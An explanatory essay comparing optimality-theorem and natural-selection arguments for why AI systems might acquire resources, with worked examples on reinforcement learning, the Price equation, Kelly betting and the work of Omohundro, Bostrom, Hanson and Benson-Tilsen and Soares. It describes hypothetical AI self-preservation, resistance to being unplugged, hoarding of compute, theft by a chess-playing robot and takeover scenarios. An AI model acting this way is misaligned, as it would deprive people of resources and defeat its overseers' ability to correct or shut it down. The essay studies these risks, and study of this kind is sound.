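# Will AI systems acquire resources? Optimality theorems and natural-selection arguments compared

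## The two arguments and the ideas they rest on

Resource acquisition means gaining control of things that are useful for many purposes, such as money, data, access to other systems, or computing power ("compute"). Researchers in AI safety, which studies how AI systems might cause harm and how to prevent it, have long asked whether capable AI systems would acquire resources without being told to. This matters because people need the same resources, and a system that held a lot of them could be hard to correct or switch off. Two arguments support the answer yes. They are easy to confuse because both conclude that "AI systems will seek resources", but this means something different in each argument.

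The first argument concerns a single agent, a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. For almost any goal, an agent can do better with more money, compute and time, and it can do nothing once it is switched off. An agent that chooses well will therefore tend to keep itself running and gather resources, even if its designers never gave it a desire for either. The claim that some means, such as survival and resources, serve almost any final goal is called instrumental convergence. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a version of it for idealised agents that always act in the best possible way. Power-seeking here means choosing actions that leave the agent able to reach more outcomes, which need not involve power over people. The argument predicts the behaviour of one system, which in a given situation will probably take the action that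 leaves it more options.

The second argument does not assume that AI systems have goals. It assumes that many different AI systems exist, that new ones resemble those they descend from, and that some kinds spread faster than others. If the kinds that gather resources spread faster, perhaps because they earn more and their owners can afford to run more copies, they will make up a growing share of all AI systems. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) attributes this to competition among companies and militaries. The prediction is about which kinds of system will become common or come to hold most of the resources, not about what any particular system will do.

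The two arguments are called individual-level prediction and population-level prediction. The first draws on reinforcement learning and the second on evolutionary biology.

### A robot that collects cans

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system learns from numerical rewards which actions to take. Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, uses the example of a robot that collects cans. At each step the robot can search for a can, wait for someone to bring it one, or go back to its base and recharge. Searching works better than waiting but drains the battery, and if the battery dies, someone has to rescue the robot. The robot chooses based on whether its battery is high or low, and its reward is the number of cans it collects.

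The battery level is the state. The robot and its surroundings form a Markov decision process, a model of states, actions and transitions in which what comes next depends on the present state and action, not on earlier ones. The robot fits this model because the chance that a search will drain the battery depends on the current charge and not on what the robot did before. A reward function is the rule that supplies the numbers. The robot's reward depends on both the state and the action, while Turner and colleagues use a simpler kind of reward function that depends only on the state. A policy is a rule that determines what the agent does in each state. "Search when the battery is high, recharge when it is low" is a policy, and so is "always wait". With two states and three actions, there are nine policies if the robot never picks at random.

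An optimal policy collects the most reward over time. We can use made-up numbers to illustrate how to find one. Suppose searching on a high battery brings in 3 cans and leaves the battery low half the time. Waiting brings in 1 can and uses no charge, while recharging brings in nothing and restores the battery. Searching on a low battery is equally likely to bring in 3 cans and leave the battery low or to end in a rescue, which counts as minus 3 cans and returns the robot fully charged. Each can counts for 0.9 of a can collected one step earlier. This discount rate keeps the total finite.

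A robot that always waits is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, which comes to 10 cans. For the robot that searches on a high battery and recharges on a low one, write H and L for the value of starting high or low:

H = 3 + 0.9 × (½H + ½L)

L = 0 + 0.9 × H

Substituting the second line into the first gives H = 3 + 0.855H, so H is about 20.7 and L is about 18.6. No other policy does better. With a low battery, waiting for one step before returning to the plan is worth 1 + 0.9 × 18.6, or about 17.8, and searching for one step is worth about 17.7, both less than L. One-step changes with a high battery don't improve on the plan either, and in a Markov decision process this is enough to prove the policy optimal.

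Recharging collects no cans, but it is part of the optimal policy because a full battery lets the robot collect cans later. Recharging would usually still be optimal if the robot delivered letters or swept floors instead. This is a simple example of the first argument, with battery charge as the resource.

The recycling-robot example also shows why the claim is about most reward functions, not all. A robot that earned its reward only while its battery was low would never recharge. Even for the can-collecting robot, the best policy changes with the details of the setup. With its basic settings, the Wolfram Demonstrations Project's *Recycling Robot in Reinforcement Learning*, an interactive version of the example, gives the same policy of searching when the battery is high and recharging when it is low. Changing one transition probability to 0.9 makes searching optimal at both battery levels,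 and making the rewards for searching and waiting equal makes waiting another optimal action at both. So the optimal policy depends on both the reward function and the environment. When Turner and colleagues write that optimal policies "tend to" take an action, they mean that the action is optimal for most reward functions in the given environment.

Nobody computes an optimal policy for a large AI system. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that dynamic programming, a family of methods for finding optimal policies exactly, applies when the rules of the environment are known and the states and actions are few enough to list. Otherwise a system has to learn a good policy from experience, and that policy may not be optimal. Turner and colleagues proved their results for optimal policies and left learned ones to future work.

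### Three conditions for selection

The second argument rests on the theory of natural selection, which requires few biological assumptions. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's theory to three principles: individuals in a population differ, different variants survive and reproduce at different rates, and parents and offspring are correlated in how much each contributes to later generations. While all three hold, the population will change. The principles are usually called variation, differential fitness and heredity. For AI systems, fitness is the rate at which a variant's copies, or the resources it controls, grow.

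Lewontin's 1985 restatement of the principles requires offspring to resemble their parents in their traits, while the earlier version required resemblance only in success. This difference doesn't affect the examples below. The logical form of the principles matters more. *Evolution and Natural Selection*, a philosophy of biology chapter that quotes the 1985 version, treats it as a conditional statement: if a trait meets the three conditions, we should expect it to evolve. Lewontin's principles therefore cannot settle whether the traits of AI systems meet those conditions, which is a separate, factual question.

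The principles do not specify a mechanism of inheritance, so traits could be passed on by imitation instead of genes. They also do not require scarcity. If two strains of bacteria are growing in more broth than they can use, selection still occurs when one divides faster than the other. The individuals do not have to be organisms either. Lewontin describes experiments with RNA molecules that an enzyme copies in a test tube. With an inhibitor in the mixture, the ordinary RNA took 4.1 minutes to double and a resistant mutant took 2.0. In 8.2 minutes, then, the ordinary type grows fourfold and the mutant about seventeenfold, though the molecules have no goals. Without the inhibitor, both types doubled every minute and the mutant had no advantage, so a variant's fitness depends on its environment.

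For AI, the unit of selection (the thing that people copy or drop) might be a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training), a system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation), a whole product or a firm. Hendrycks restates heredity as "retention", which requires only that each new version resemble the one before. He adds that AI systems "need not intend to maximize their fitness" for selection to make them behave as if they did.

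### One hundred agents

Suppose 100 AI agents each do some job for their owners. Twenty are hoarders, which each keep one unit of compute beyond what their job requires, and the other 80 keep nothing spare. Over one round of copying, the number of hoarders grows by a factor of 1.5, from 20 to 30, while the number of other agents stays at 80. Hoarders now make up 30 of the 110 agents, or 27.3%, up from 20%, although no agent has changed its behaviour.

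If the growth factors stay constant, the hoarders' share rises to 36% after the second round, passes half in the fourth, and is about 93.5% after ten. As in the broth with two bacterial strains, all 80 frugal agents are still there, and only their share has shrunk.

Evolutionary theorists have a standard way to do the accounting, the Price equation, after George Price. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, derives it in a few lines. Divide the population into types. Let q be a type's share of the population, w its growth factor and z the amount of some trait in it, here spare compute per agent. Let W and Z be the population averages of w and z, and let a prime mark the value one round later. The average trait changes by

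Z′ − Z = Σ q′z′ − Σ qz

Add and subtract Σ q′z, regroup, and the change falls into two parts:

Z′ − Z = Σ (q′ − q) z + Σ q′ (z′ − z)

The first sum collects the effect of types becoming more or less common, with each type's trait held at its old value. The second collects the effect of the trait changing within each type's line of descent. Since a type's new share is its old share times w/W, the same equation also has a statistical form, which is the one most often printed:

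Z′ − Z = Cov(w, z)/W + E(w(z′ − z))/W

Cov is the covariance of two quantities, which is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. E is an average over the whole population. The first term is the selection term. The second is often called the transmission term, although Frank warns that it includes everything the first leaves out, even the effects of lightning strikes.

For the 100 agents, W is 0.2 × 1.5 + 0.8 × 1.0 = 1.1. The average of w times z is 0.2 × 1.5 × 1 = 0.30, and the product of the two averages is 1.1 × 0.2 = 0.22, so the covariance is 0.08. The selection term is 0.08/1.1, or about 0.073. The transmission term is zero because every copy keeps as much spare compute as its original. Selection therefore accounts for the whole rise in average spare compute, from 0.2 to 0.273 units per agent.

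In the opposite case, there are the same 20 hoarders and 80 others, but both types grow by a factor of 1.1. There are again 110 agents, and 20% are still hoarders. During the round, every agent also learns to keep 0.073 more units of compute than before. The covariance is zero because growth no longer varies, and the transmission term is 0.073. Average spare compute rises from 0.2 to 0.273, as it did before.

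In *The Organism as the Subject and Object of Evolution*, Levins and Lewontin (1983) call the two kinds of change transformational and variational. In transformational change, every member of a collection changes. The universe's stars evolve this way because each star passes through the same life history, from main sequence to red giant to white dwarf. In variational change, the proportions of different types shift while the members stay as they are. Levins and Lewontin thought that Darwin broke with earlier theories of history by proposing variational change, and that the evolution of living organisms was the only known process that worked this way.

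The two terms can also offset each other. If the hoarders again grow by a factor of 1.5, but developers retrain each hoarder and its copies to keep 0.73 units instead of 1, the average stays at 0.2, and someone watching only the average would miss both changes.

| Case | Growth factor, hoarders and others | Change within lines | Share descended from hoarders | Average spare compute | Selection term | Transmission term |
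|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection alone | 1.5 and 1.0 | none | 20% to 27.3% | 0.2 to 0.273 | +0.073 | 0 |
| Learning alone | 1.1 and 1.1 | every agent keeps 0.073 more | 20% to 20% | 0.2 to 0.273 | 0 | +0.073 |
| Selection against retraining | 1.5 and 1.0 | hoarders go from 1 to 0.73 | 20% to 27.3% | 0.2 to 0.2 | +0.073 | −0.073 |

In the first two cases even the totals are the same, with 110 agents holding 30 spare units between them. To tell the cases apart, an observer has to know which agents descend from which. Frank defines a type's new share as the fraction of the later population that descends from that type, whatever those descendants are now like, so a hoarder's copy that has stopped hoarding still counts towards the hoarders' line. The equation lets an observer calculate the next population from the growth factors and the changes within lines, or work back to the growth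 factors from both populations and the lines of descent.

The equation alone can't be used to forecast how a population will change. Frank calls it a mathematical equivalence, true of any two populations with a mapping between them, and in its general form it lacks the information needed to follow a population through several rounds. The figure of 93.5% after ten rounds depends on the added assumption that the growth factors never change. A selection argument about AI therefore depends on how much AI systems differ, how closely new ones resemble old ones, and above all whether the ones that gather resources grow faster. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives the same equation while reviewing the theory of biological evolution, calling the transmission term the mutation term, and then builds a separate model for AI systems that design their successors.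 He points out that such a system may design a descendant that has little in common with it after a single generation, in which case there is no reason to expect the transmission term to be small.

### When one prediction holds and the other fails

The first argument can be right about every hoarder while hoarding becomes rarer. Suppose each of the 20 hoarders hoards because spare compute helps with its goal, and will go on hoarding whenever it gets the chance. If their owners read the bills and shut half of them down, the hoarders' growth factor is 0.5, and after one round there are 10 hoarders among 90 agents, or 11.1%. In a simpler case, a population of 100 identical hoarders, the first argument may be right about all of them, but selection has no variation to act on.

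Hoarding can also spread among agents that have no goal it serves. A mistake in a configuration file might stop some agents from releasing the machines they rent, and an instrumental account of their behaviour would then be wrong. If the number of these agents still grows by a factor of 1.5 each round, perhaps because spare machines let them answer customers faster, hoarders will fill the population. After the tenth round they would make up more than nine agents in ten, although a tester who followed one of the 80 original frugal agents would never see it hoard.

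The two arguments differ partly in what they mean by "most". The theorems about optimal policies are about most of the reward functions an agent could conceivably have, while the selection argument is about most of the agents that exist. The theorems could therefore be true even if no existing agent gathered resources, because developers might have built only systems with the exceptional reward functions. The share of existing agents that hoard also doesn't determine what a particular agent will do. In the first round of the example, the chance that an agent picked at random is a hoarder rises from 20% to 27.3%, but the chance for any particular agent stays at zero or one throughout.

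Both predictions can hold at once. Agents that hoard on purpose may also be the ones that spread, and then both terms of the Price equation can be positive. Retraining agents to hoard less acts on the transmission term, while deciding which agents get copied or receive more compute acts on the selection term. In the table's last case, the developers who rely on retraining alone have to keep retraining. If the hoarders' growth advantage persists, their lines make up 36% of the population after the second round, and holding the average at 0.2 means cutting their spare compute again, from 0.73 units to about 0.56. If the advantage came from the spare compute, it should shrink as the compute does, which would make the task easier.

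## 1950 to 2004: selection without intention, from firms to the far future

Economists made the population-level argument about firms decades before anyone made it about AI systems. Their textbooks assumed that a firm maximizes profit, and critics objected that managers don't know enough to do so. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, accepted this objection but argued that economists could still make useful predictions.

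"Maximise profit" is poor advice in an uncertain world because every action has a range of possible results. If one action offers a higher average profit and another a smaller chance of disaster, neither clearly maximises profit. Markets work without anyone following this advice, because firms that make profits stay in business and firms that make losses disappear, whatever their managers intended. To survive, a firm only has to do better than its actual competitors, just as the fastest runner wins a race even if nobody tries hard.

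Alchian illustrated this with thousands of travellers who leave Chicago on roads picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations, so the travellers on every other road soon run out of petrol. Someone who knew where the stations were could predict which road would still have traffic without knowing anything about the travellers. If the petrol stations were moved to another road, the travellers stranded there could set off again, and the traffic would shift although nobody had changed route.

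Alchian's example about wages is closer to real economics. Suppose wages rise, and every employer truthfully tells a survey that he has not changed the size of his workforce. Firms that already used less labour per machine now have lower costs than the others, so more of them survive, and the average firm ends up using less labour. Using the employers' answers to forecast the industry would therefore be misleading. Alchian's prediction is about the new set of firms and does not require any single firm to change, which makes it a case of what Levins and Lewontin later called variational change.

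Alchian argued that how common a behaviour becomes depends on the probability that some firm tries it and the probability that a firm which tries it survives. Firms can also survive by luck. Alchian illustrated this with an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, each pair stopping when its players are level again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. A firm that has lasted a century may likewise owe its age to chance, and nobody can tell without knowing how many firms started.

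Alchian thought real firms copy whatever seems to have worked for others, rather than acting at random. Sometimes they copy it badly and find something better by accident. He compared imitation to heredity, innovation to mutation, and positive profits to natural selection.

### Survivors and optimisers

Milton Friedman drew a stronger conclusion in his 1953 essay *The Methodology of Positive Economics*. He argued that a firm whose behaviour happens to be consistent with maximising returns will prosper and gain resources to expand, while other firms will lose resources. Economists may therefore treat firms as if they maximised profit, however managers make their decisions. If this held for AI systems, the two arguments about resource acquisition would merge, because selection would leave only systems that behave like optimal agents, which the optimality theorems describe.

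In Alchian's weaker account, firms need positive profits to survive, not the highest possible ones, and may never converge on the best action. Even so, Econlib's biography of Alchian says he thought surviving companies came close to maximising profits. Manne and Zywicki (2014), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Behavioral Economic Theory*, read him as holding that firms cannot maximise, but that economists can model them as if they did because markets "adopt" the firms that fit best. Levallois (2009), in *One analogy can hide another*, notes that evolutionary economists and defenders of the maximising firm both value Alchian's paper highly.

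Sidney Winter objected in his 1964 paper *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm* that selection can act only on behaviour that lasts. If a firm happens to choose the most profitable action this year and chooses at random again next year, its success does not make that action more common. Selection also requires profitable firms to grow, and an owner may prefer to take the profits out.

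Richard Nelson and Winter built a theory on this point in their 1982 book *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*. Firms run on routines, or settled ways of doing things, which play the part of genes. A firm keeps a routine while results are acceptable and looks for another when they are not. Copying a rival's routine is difficult because much of the know-how is unwritten. Conditions may also change before selection finishes, leaving firms with routines suited to an earlier market. Even in steady conditions, the winning routine is only the best of those that firms have tried. Alchian had made a similar point with the example of a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks, which can climb to the top of one rock without ever finding the top of the mound.

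These objections weaken Friedman's claim more than Alchian's, because Alchian's did not require survivors to be optimal. Not all of them apply to AI. Developers can copy a model's weights exactly, which removes the difficulty of imitation, but selection is still limited to the systems that people have built, and the conditions those systems compete in may change quickly.

### Which bets survive

Even with perfect copying and steady conditions, selection may not favour the behaviour with the highest average return. Suppose a bet doubles the stake with probability 0.6 and loses it otherwise. A bettor who stakes everything multiplies expected wealth by 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 each round, so over 20 rounds expected wealth grows about 38-fold. But a single loss leaves the bettor with nothing, and the probability of winning all 20 rounds is 0.6 to the power of 20, or about 0.00004. The average is high only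 because a rare winner ends up with more than a million times the starting sum.

A bettor who stakes a share f of current wealth ends each round with 1 + f or 1 − f times as much. In a long run of bets, about six in ten win, so the typical growth rate is the average logarithm of these factors:

g(f) = 0.6 × ln(1 + f) + 0.4 × ln(1 − f)

The slope of g is 0.6/(1 + f) − 0.4/(1 − f), which is zero at f = 0.2. Staking a fifth therefore gives the fastest typical growth, about 2% a round. Gamblers and investors call this rule the Kelly criterion, after John Kelly's 1956 work.

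| Share staked | Growth of expected wealth per round | Typical growth per round | Typical wealth after 20 rounds, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 2% | 1.5% | 1.35 |
| One fifth | 4% | 2.0% | 1.50 |
| Two fifths | 8% | −0.2% | 0.95 |
| Everything | 20% | ruin | 0 |

The bettor who stakes two fifths of their wealth in every round tends to get poorer, even though each bet is favourable. The policy that maximises expected wealth is to stake everything in every round, and an agent that follows it almost never survives.

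### Many copies and one risk

The result changes when there are many bettors of each type. Brennan and Lo (2011) showed in *The Origin of Behavior* that what selection favours depends on whether the members of a population run separate risks or share one. The betting example shows the difference if copies of an agent replace the money. A copy that wins becomes two, and a copy that loses disappears. Both types start with a million copies. Each round, the bold type risks all of its copies and the cautious type risks a fifth.

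If each copy's bet has its own outcome, luck averages out, and each round multiplies the bold type by very close to 1.2 and the cautious type by about 1.04. After 20 rounds there are about 38.3 million bold copies and 2.2 million cautious ones, so nearly 95% of the population is bold.

If a single outcome decides every copy's bet, the bold type doubles until the first loss and then has no copies left. The cautious type's number of copies is multiplied by 1.2 after a win and by 0.8 after a loss, and after 20 rounds it typically has about 1.5 million. The bold type still has an 8% chance of winning the first five rounds, which would give it 32 million copies against 2.5 million cautious ones. An observer at that point could easily conclude that selection favours boldness.

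In Brennan and Lo's own model, each individual chooses between two actions, and offspring behave as their parents did. Suppose that action A succeeds with probability p and action B succeeds whenever A fails, that the outcome is the same for everyone, and that an individual who chose correctly has m offspring while the others have none. If a share f of a large lineage chooses A, the lineage grows by a factor of mf when A succeeds and m(1 − f) when B does. Its average logarithmic growth is

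ln m + p × ln f + (1 − p) × ln(1 − f)

This is highest when f = p, which is called probability matching. With p = 0.6 and m = 2, the two factors are 1.2 and 0.8, the same as for the bettor who stakes a fifth. An individual could expect 1.2 offspring by always choosing A, compared with 1.04 by mixing. But a lineage whose members all choose A dies out the first time B succeeds. Brennan and Lo conclude that shared risk can produce behaviour that is worse for the individual but best for the population, while under separate risks the same behaviour is best for both. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) extends the framework to AI systems that direct their own improvement.

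Whether AI systems that gather resources face separate or shared risks could depend on how people respond. If an owner catches one copy hoarding compute and shuts down only that copy, the copies' risks are separate, and hoarding can spread despite frequent shutdowns. If the developer instead withdraws the whole version, the copies share the risk, and one discovery can eliminate them all.

*Evolution and Market Behavior* (1992), by the economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley, found that markets need not leave the money with the investors whose beliefs are correct. The table above shows why. Suppose one bettor knows that the probability of winning is 0.6 but likes risk and so stakes two fifths of their wealth each round. Another wrongly believes that the probability is 0.55 and follows the Kelly rule, which means staking a tenth. The mistaken bettor's wealth typically grows by 1.5% a round,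 while the well-informed bettor's shrinks.

In a later paper, *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (2006), Blume and Easley let investors decide how much to save and found conditions under which correct beliefs do win. If investors are equally patient and can trade claims on every possible outcome, those with wrong beliefs lose their wealth, whatever their taste for risk, because they pay too much for claims on outcomes that seldom happen. The result can fail when some of those claims can't be traded.

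### The fastest colonists

The economist Robin Hanson applied selection to the distant future in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998). He considered a civilisation spreading between the stars, where each colony grows at one star and then launches "seeds" to found colonies at others. He assumed that colonies want different things and make their own decisions, and that whoever reaches an empty star first keeps it. He thought property rights would be especially hard to enforce against ships that travel at a large fraction of the speed of light.

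If each colony at the edge of the expansion founds two new ones on average, some colonies could give up part of that growth for speed, for instance by launching earlier with fewer resources. They would pull ahead and become the new edge. This continues until colonies have no more growth to trade for speed, so at a stable edge a colony may launch an enormous number of seeds, of which on average one survives to found another colony. The colonies that remain at the edge are those that use all their resources to stay there, whatever the first colonists valued.

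Hanson compared the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. His colonists take only resources that yield a quick return, and would ignore a star's light or a cloud of dust if using it took too long. Strong selection for gathering resources could therefore leave most resources untouched. He offered this as one way to reconcile a past wave of alien colonisation with the apparently unused matter that astronomers see.

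Other writers had reached the opposite conclusion by similar reasoning. Hanson quotes the astronomer Michael Papagiannis, who argued in 1984 that only civilisations which overcame their drive for material growth would survive the limits to that growth, and that "stable, highly ethical and spiritual civilizations" would therefore fill the galaxy. Both men appeal to selection but disagree about what kills a civilisation, which the logic of selection does not determine.

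Hanson's prediction depends on his assumptions about risk and distance. He treats colonists as nearly indifferent to risk because seeds far apart mostly face separate dangers, like the bold copies that each have their own bet, and he cites Blume and Easley's 1992 paper in support. He adds that this approximation is less safe for dangers shared across large regions, such as a gamma-ray burst. Distance matters because selection works over generations. *Space races*, a later paper on settling the universe quickly, points out that Hanson's colonists make short hops and so pass through many generations, whereas ships that travelled very long distances would need few, giving competition less chance to reshape what colonists want.

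### What competition could wear away

In his 2004 essay *The Future of Human Evolution*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers what would be left of human values in a future population of digital minds that can copy and alter themselves. In one of his two main scenarios, minds hand over more and more of their mental work to specialised modules that do it better, until the economy is full of intelligent activity but nobody is conscious. In the other, minds remain conscious but do nothing except work, because they outcompete minds that spend time on play, art or friendship.

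Either outcome can occur without anyone wanting it. People may enjoy music and humour because these once helped their ancestors survive or find mates, but music and humour won't necessarily help digital minds compete. If they don't, a mind that spends resources on them will control a shrinking share of all resources, like the frugal agents among the 100, even if it never gives up either one.

Bostrom's remedy is a singleton, his term for a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, such as a democratic world government, a dictatorship or a dominant machine. A singleton could change growth rates without forbidding competition, for example by taxing activity that nobody values and supporting minds that live in ways worth preserving. In terms of the Price equation, it would act on the selection term. A group that only refused to compete would leave the growth rates unchanged,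 and its own share would fall.

Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, argues that a world government is only one possible way to stop practices that give a competitive advantage but that almost no one wants. Strong agreements among many powers could also stop them, as could technology that made defence much easier than attack, since communities could then ignore their rivals. Assadi's historical example is the rise of farming. Early farmers were often less healthy than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people on the same land, and farmers tended to win fights over territory. Most of the world ended up farming, although no one had chosen this for the world as a whole.

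Many practices that look like competitive disadvantages have survived in the recent past, which may seem to count against all of this. Assadi replies that wealth well above subsistence leaves room for such practices, and that rapid technological change keeps altering which ones are advantageous. If growth and invention slowed, selection would have time to eliminate the disadvantageous ones. The remedies also carry dangers. A singleton with bad aims would have no rival to check it, and Assadi accepts that attempts to stop competition from eroding human values may be futile or may create serious risks.

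## 2008 to 2016: resources as a means to almost any goal

Hanson's colonists end up gathering resources because colonies that do anything else fall behind, and his argument does not depend on how any colonist thinks. Steve Omohundro, who ran a company called Self-Aware Systems that was working on AI able to improve itself, instead attributed resource gathering to the agent itself. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he claimed that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would share certain "drives", meaning tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

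The paper argues that a system with goals will first try to model its own workings and improve itself. It will then clarify its goals and express them as a utility function, a rule that scores each outcome by how much the system prefers it. It will behave more like the rational agent in economics textbooks, and protect both its utility function and its means of measuring success. It will also protect itself from harm, acquire resources and use them efficiently. Omohundro (2007), in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, had given a shorter list of drives consisting of efficiency, self-preservation, acquisition and creativity.

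### From consistency to resources

Omohundro had to explain why systems of very different designs would all end up rational in the economists' sense. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had derived the rule of maximising expected utility from a list of axioms about sensible choice. Expected utility is the average utility of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A machine need not obey these axioms, so Omohundro recast the result in terms of what an agent loses by breaking them. Such an agent has "vulnerabilities", situations in which it uses up resources and gains nothing by its own standards.

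One vulnerability is a circular preference. Someone who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley will keep driving between them and burning fuel. Another arises in betting. A bettor who thinks each horse in a two-horse race has a 60% chance of winning will pay 60 pence for a ticket worth £1 if the first horse wins, and another 60 pence for the same ticket on the second. Whichever horse wins, the bettor has paid £1.20 and collects £1. An agent without any vulnerabilities must behave as a rational economic agent, and a system that can rewrite itself has a reason to remove the ones it finds.

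An agent that always takes the action with the highest expected utility has a reason to acquire resources. All physical and computational work uses space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do work), and having more of them helps the agent achieve almost any goal. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, applied this to a robot whose utility function rewards only winning at chess. More computing power would improve its play, and money would buy chess books and tutors. It therefore has a reason to break into computers and rob banks, and its utility function includes no penalty for theft. It also has a reason to stop anyone from unplugging it, since it can't win games while it is off.

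The robot gains more from resources the longer it can use them. Suppose it has ten years left and wins 100 games a year. If it spends the first year earning money for hardware that raises its rate to 150, it will win 1,350 games instead of 1,000. With only two years left, the same plan would give it 150 wins instead of 200, so it would do better to play chess in both years. Omohundro allowed that an explicit goal could override a drive, though the agent's other aims would suffer somewhat, and that designers could build limits on resource use into a system's goals. He still expected the pressure to acquire more resources to persist.

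In his talks, Omohundro treats natural selection as a weaker source of rationality than self-improvement. In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) observed that competitors in markets and in nature exploit one another's irrational habits, which pushes firms and species towards rational behaviour. This pressure corrects only the mistakes that competitors are exploiting at the time. His example in the Singularity Summit talk is a bird that mistook its reflection in a car's shiny bumper for a rival and flew at it every day for a month. If the species had evolved among such bumpers, birds that ignored them would have left more offspring. A self-improving machine, by contrast, could look for its own weaknesses in situations it had never met, so it would need neither rivals nor generations of ancestors to become rational.

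The claim that an AI system will remove its own irrationalities is open to doubt. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, points out that an agent which doesn't expect to meet clever bookmakers loses little by having inconsistent beliefs, and saves effort by leaving them alone. Omohundro added the condition that removing an irrationality must not take too many resources. The case for acquiring resources still holds fairly well, because a chess robot with inconsistent betting odds can still work out that a faster computer would help it win.

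Omohundro cites human self-improvement in support of his thesis, but *AI prediction case study 5* objects that many people do not seek to improve themselves in his sense. His argument must therefore assume either that superintelligent AIs would have different motives from these people, or that these people would acquire the drives he describes if they became superintelligent.

### Any goal, similar means

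Bostrom's 2012 paper distinguishes an agent's final goals from the things it needs to achieve them. Its orthogonality thesis holds that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on what its final goal could be. Intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. A machine far more capable than any person could therefore care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

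Bostrom rejects the objection that a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover what is morally right and act on it. Even if moral facts exist and motivate everyone who fully understands them, he argues, an agent might plan superbly and still lack the ability to understand them. He accepts some exceptions to his thesis, such as a mind that urgently wants to be stupid and so does not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is about which minds are possible, not which ones developers will build.

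If intelligence is such a poor guide to final goals, predictions about an unfamiliar AI system need another basis. Bostrom bases them on his version of instrumental convergence, which holds that certain means are useful for a wide range of final goals and in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He discusses five such means and gives reasons why an agent might forgo each. Later critics have questioned the inference that agents will pursue these means because they are useful.

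| Means | Why it serves many goals | When the reason weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | An agent that still exists can go on working towards its goal | Exact copies can carry on the work |
| Goal-content integrity (keeping its final goals) | A future self with the same goals will go on pursuing them | Adopting a new goal makes its promises credible, or part of the old goal costs too much to store |
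| Cognitive enhancement | Better reasoning leads to better decisions | Reliable advice is at hand, or the improvement costs more than it brings in |
| Technological perfection | The same inputs yield more of what the agent values | Obtaining and learning the technology costs too much |
| Resource acquisition | Matter, energy and compute can serve almost any project | The agent cannot collect or use them cheaply, or rivals already hold them |

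Bostrom avoided the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. Most people file their tax returns to avoid trouble that would interfere with their other aims, but we don't usually call this a drive.

People often gather wealth for status, but Bostrom argues that a superintelligence with no society to impress would still have reasons to acquire resources beyond the compute it needs to run itself. Extra resources would let it think faster, build backups and strengthen its defences. Acquiring them could also become very easy, since one successful self-copying spacecraft could start the settlement of a large part of the universe. Even an agent that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could use more resources to check its count again and again. Each check would add less than the one before, but the agent would keep checking unless some other action had higher expected utility.

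In Bostrom's 2012 paper, a superintelligent singleton with no serious rival is the clearest case of an agent with reason to acquire resources without limit. Rivals complicate the singleton's reasons in ways that Bostrom thought nobody yet understood. Competition played the opposite role in Hanson's paper and in Bostrom's 2004 essay.

Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, had already examined AI systems that could threaten humanity but could not be confident of winning. A lower chance of winning reduces the motive to fight. Suppose a system expects 40 units of resources from cooperating, 100 from winning a conflict and none from losing one. Fighting has the higher expected return only if the chance of winning is above 40%. Below that, the goal of acquiring resources favors cooperation.

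### A universe divided into regions

Both Omohundro and Bostrom had made their arguments in prose. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, built a mathematical model of an agent acting in a universe of n regions. Each region i has a state sᵢ, and at every step the agent chooses an action in every region. The agent also holds a pool of resources, which it divides among the regions. What it allocates to a region determines which actions it can take there, and actions can use up resources or produce new ones. Its utility depends only on how the regions end up:

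U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

The agent follows whichever feasible strategy gives the highest total. It is indifferent to a region if that region's term has the same value in every state. Suppose people live in one such region, h. Regions affect one another only through the shared pool, so the agent's only reason to act in h is to obtain resources for use elsewhere.

Let u be the best total that the agent can reach in the other regions without any resources from h. The main theorem applies if the agent has a plan for those regions worth more than u, and a way of acting in h that produces the extra resources this plan needs in time. The actions in h must form what Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a "cheap lunch": every step gives back at least the resources it used, and some step yields new ones. They can use only resources that the better plan leaves free. Every optimal strategy then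 takes resources from h, because a strategy that takes nothing from h can reach at most u elsewhere, the combined plan reaches more than u, and h itself contributes the same amount either way.

The theorem has a version for an agent that cares somewhat about h. Let Δ be the difference in utility between the best and worst states of h. The agent will still take resources from h if the better plan is worth more than u + Δ.

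Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the model with a "Bit Universe", where each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which destroys the bit and releases one unit of energy. It can spend a unit to turn a 0 into a 1 or the reverse. Its goal is to have as many 1s as possible at the end, weighted by region.

A small example has two regions of four bits each. The agent's own region starts as 0000, and each 1 there is worth 1. Region h starts as 1111, and each 1 there is worth w. The agent starts with no energy. If it leaves h alone, it must burn two of its own bits to turn the other two into 1s, so u is 2. If it burns all of h, it can turn all four of its own bits into 1s, for a total of 4.

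| Value of each 1 in h (w) | Total if the agent spares h | Total if it burns two bits of h | Total if it burns all of h | Best choice |
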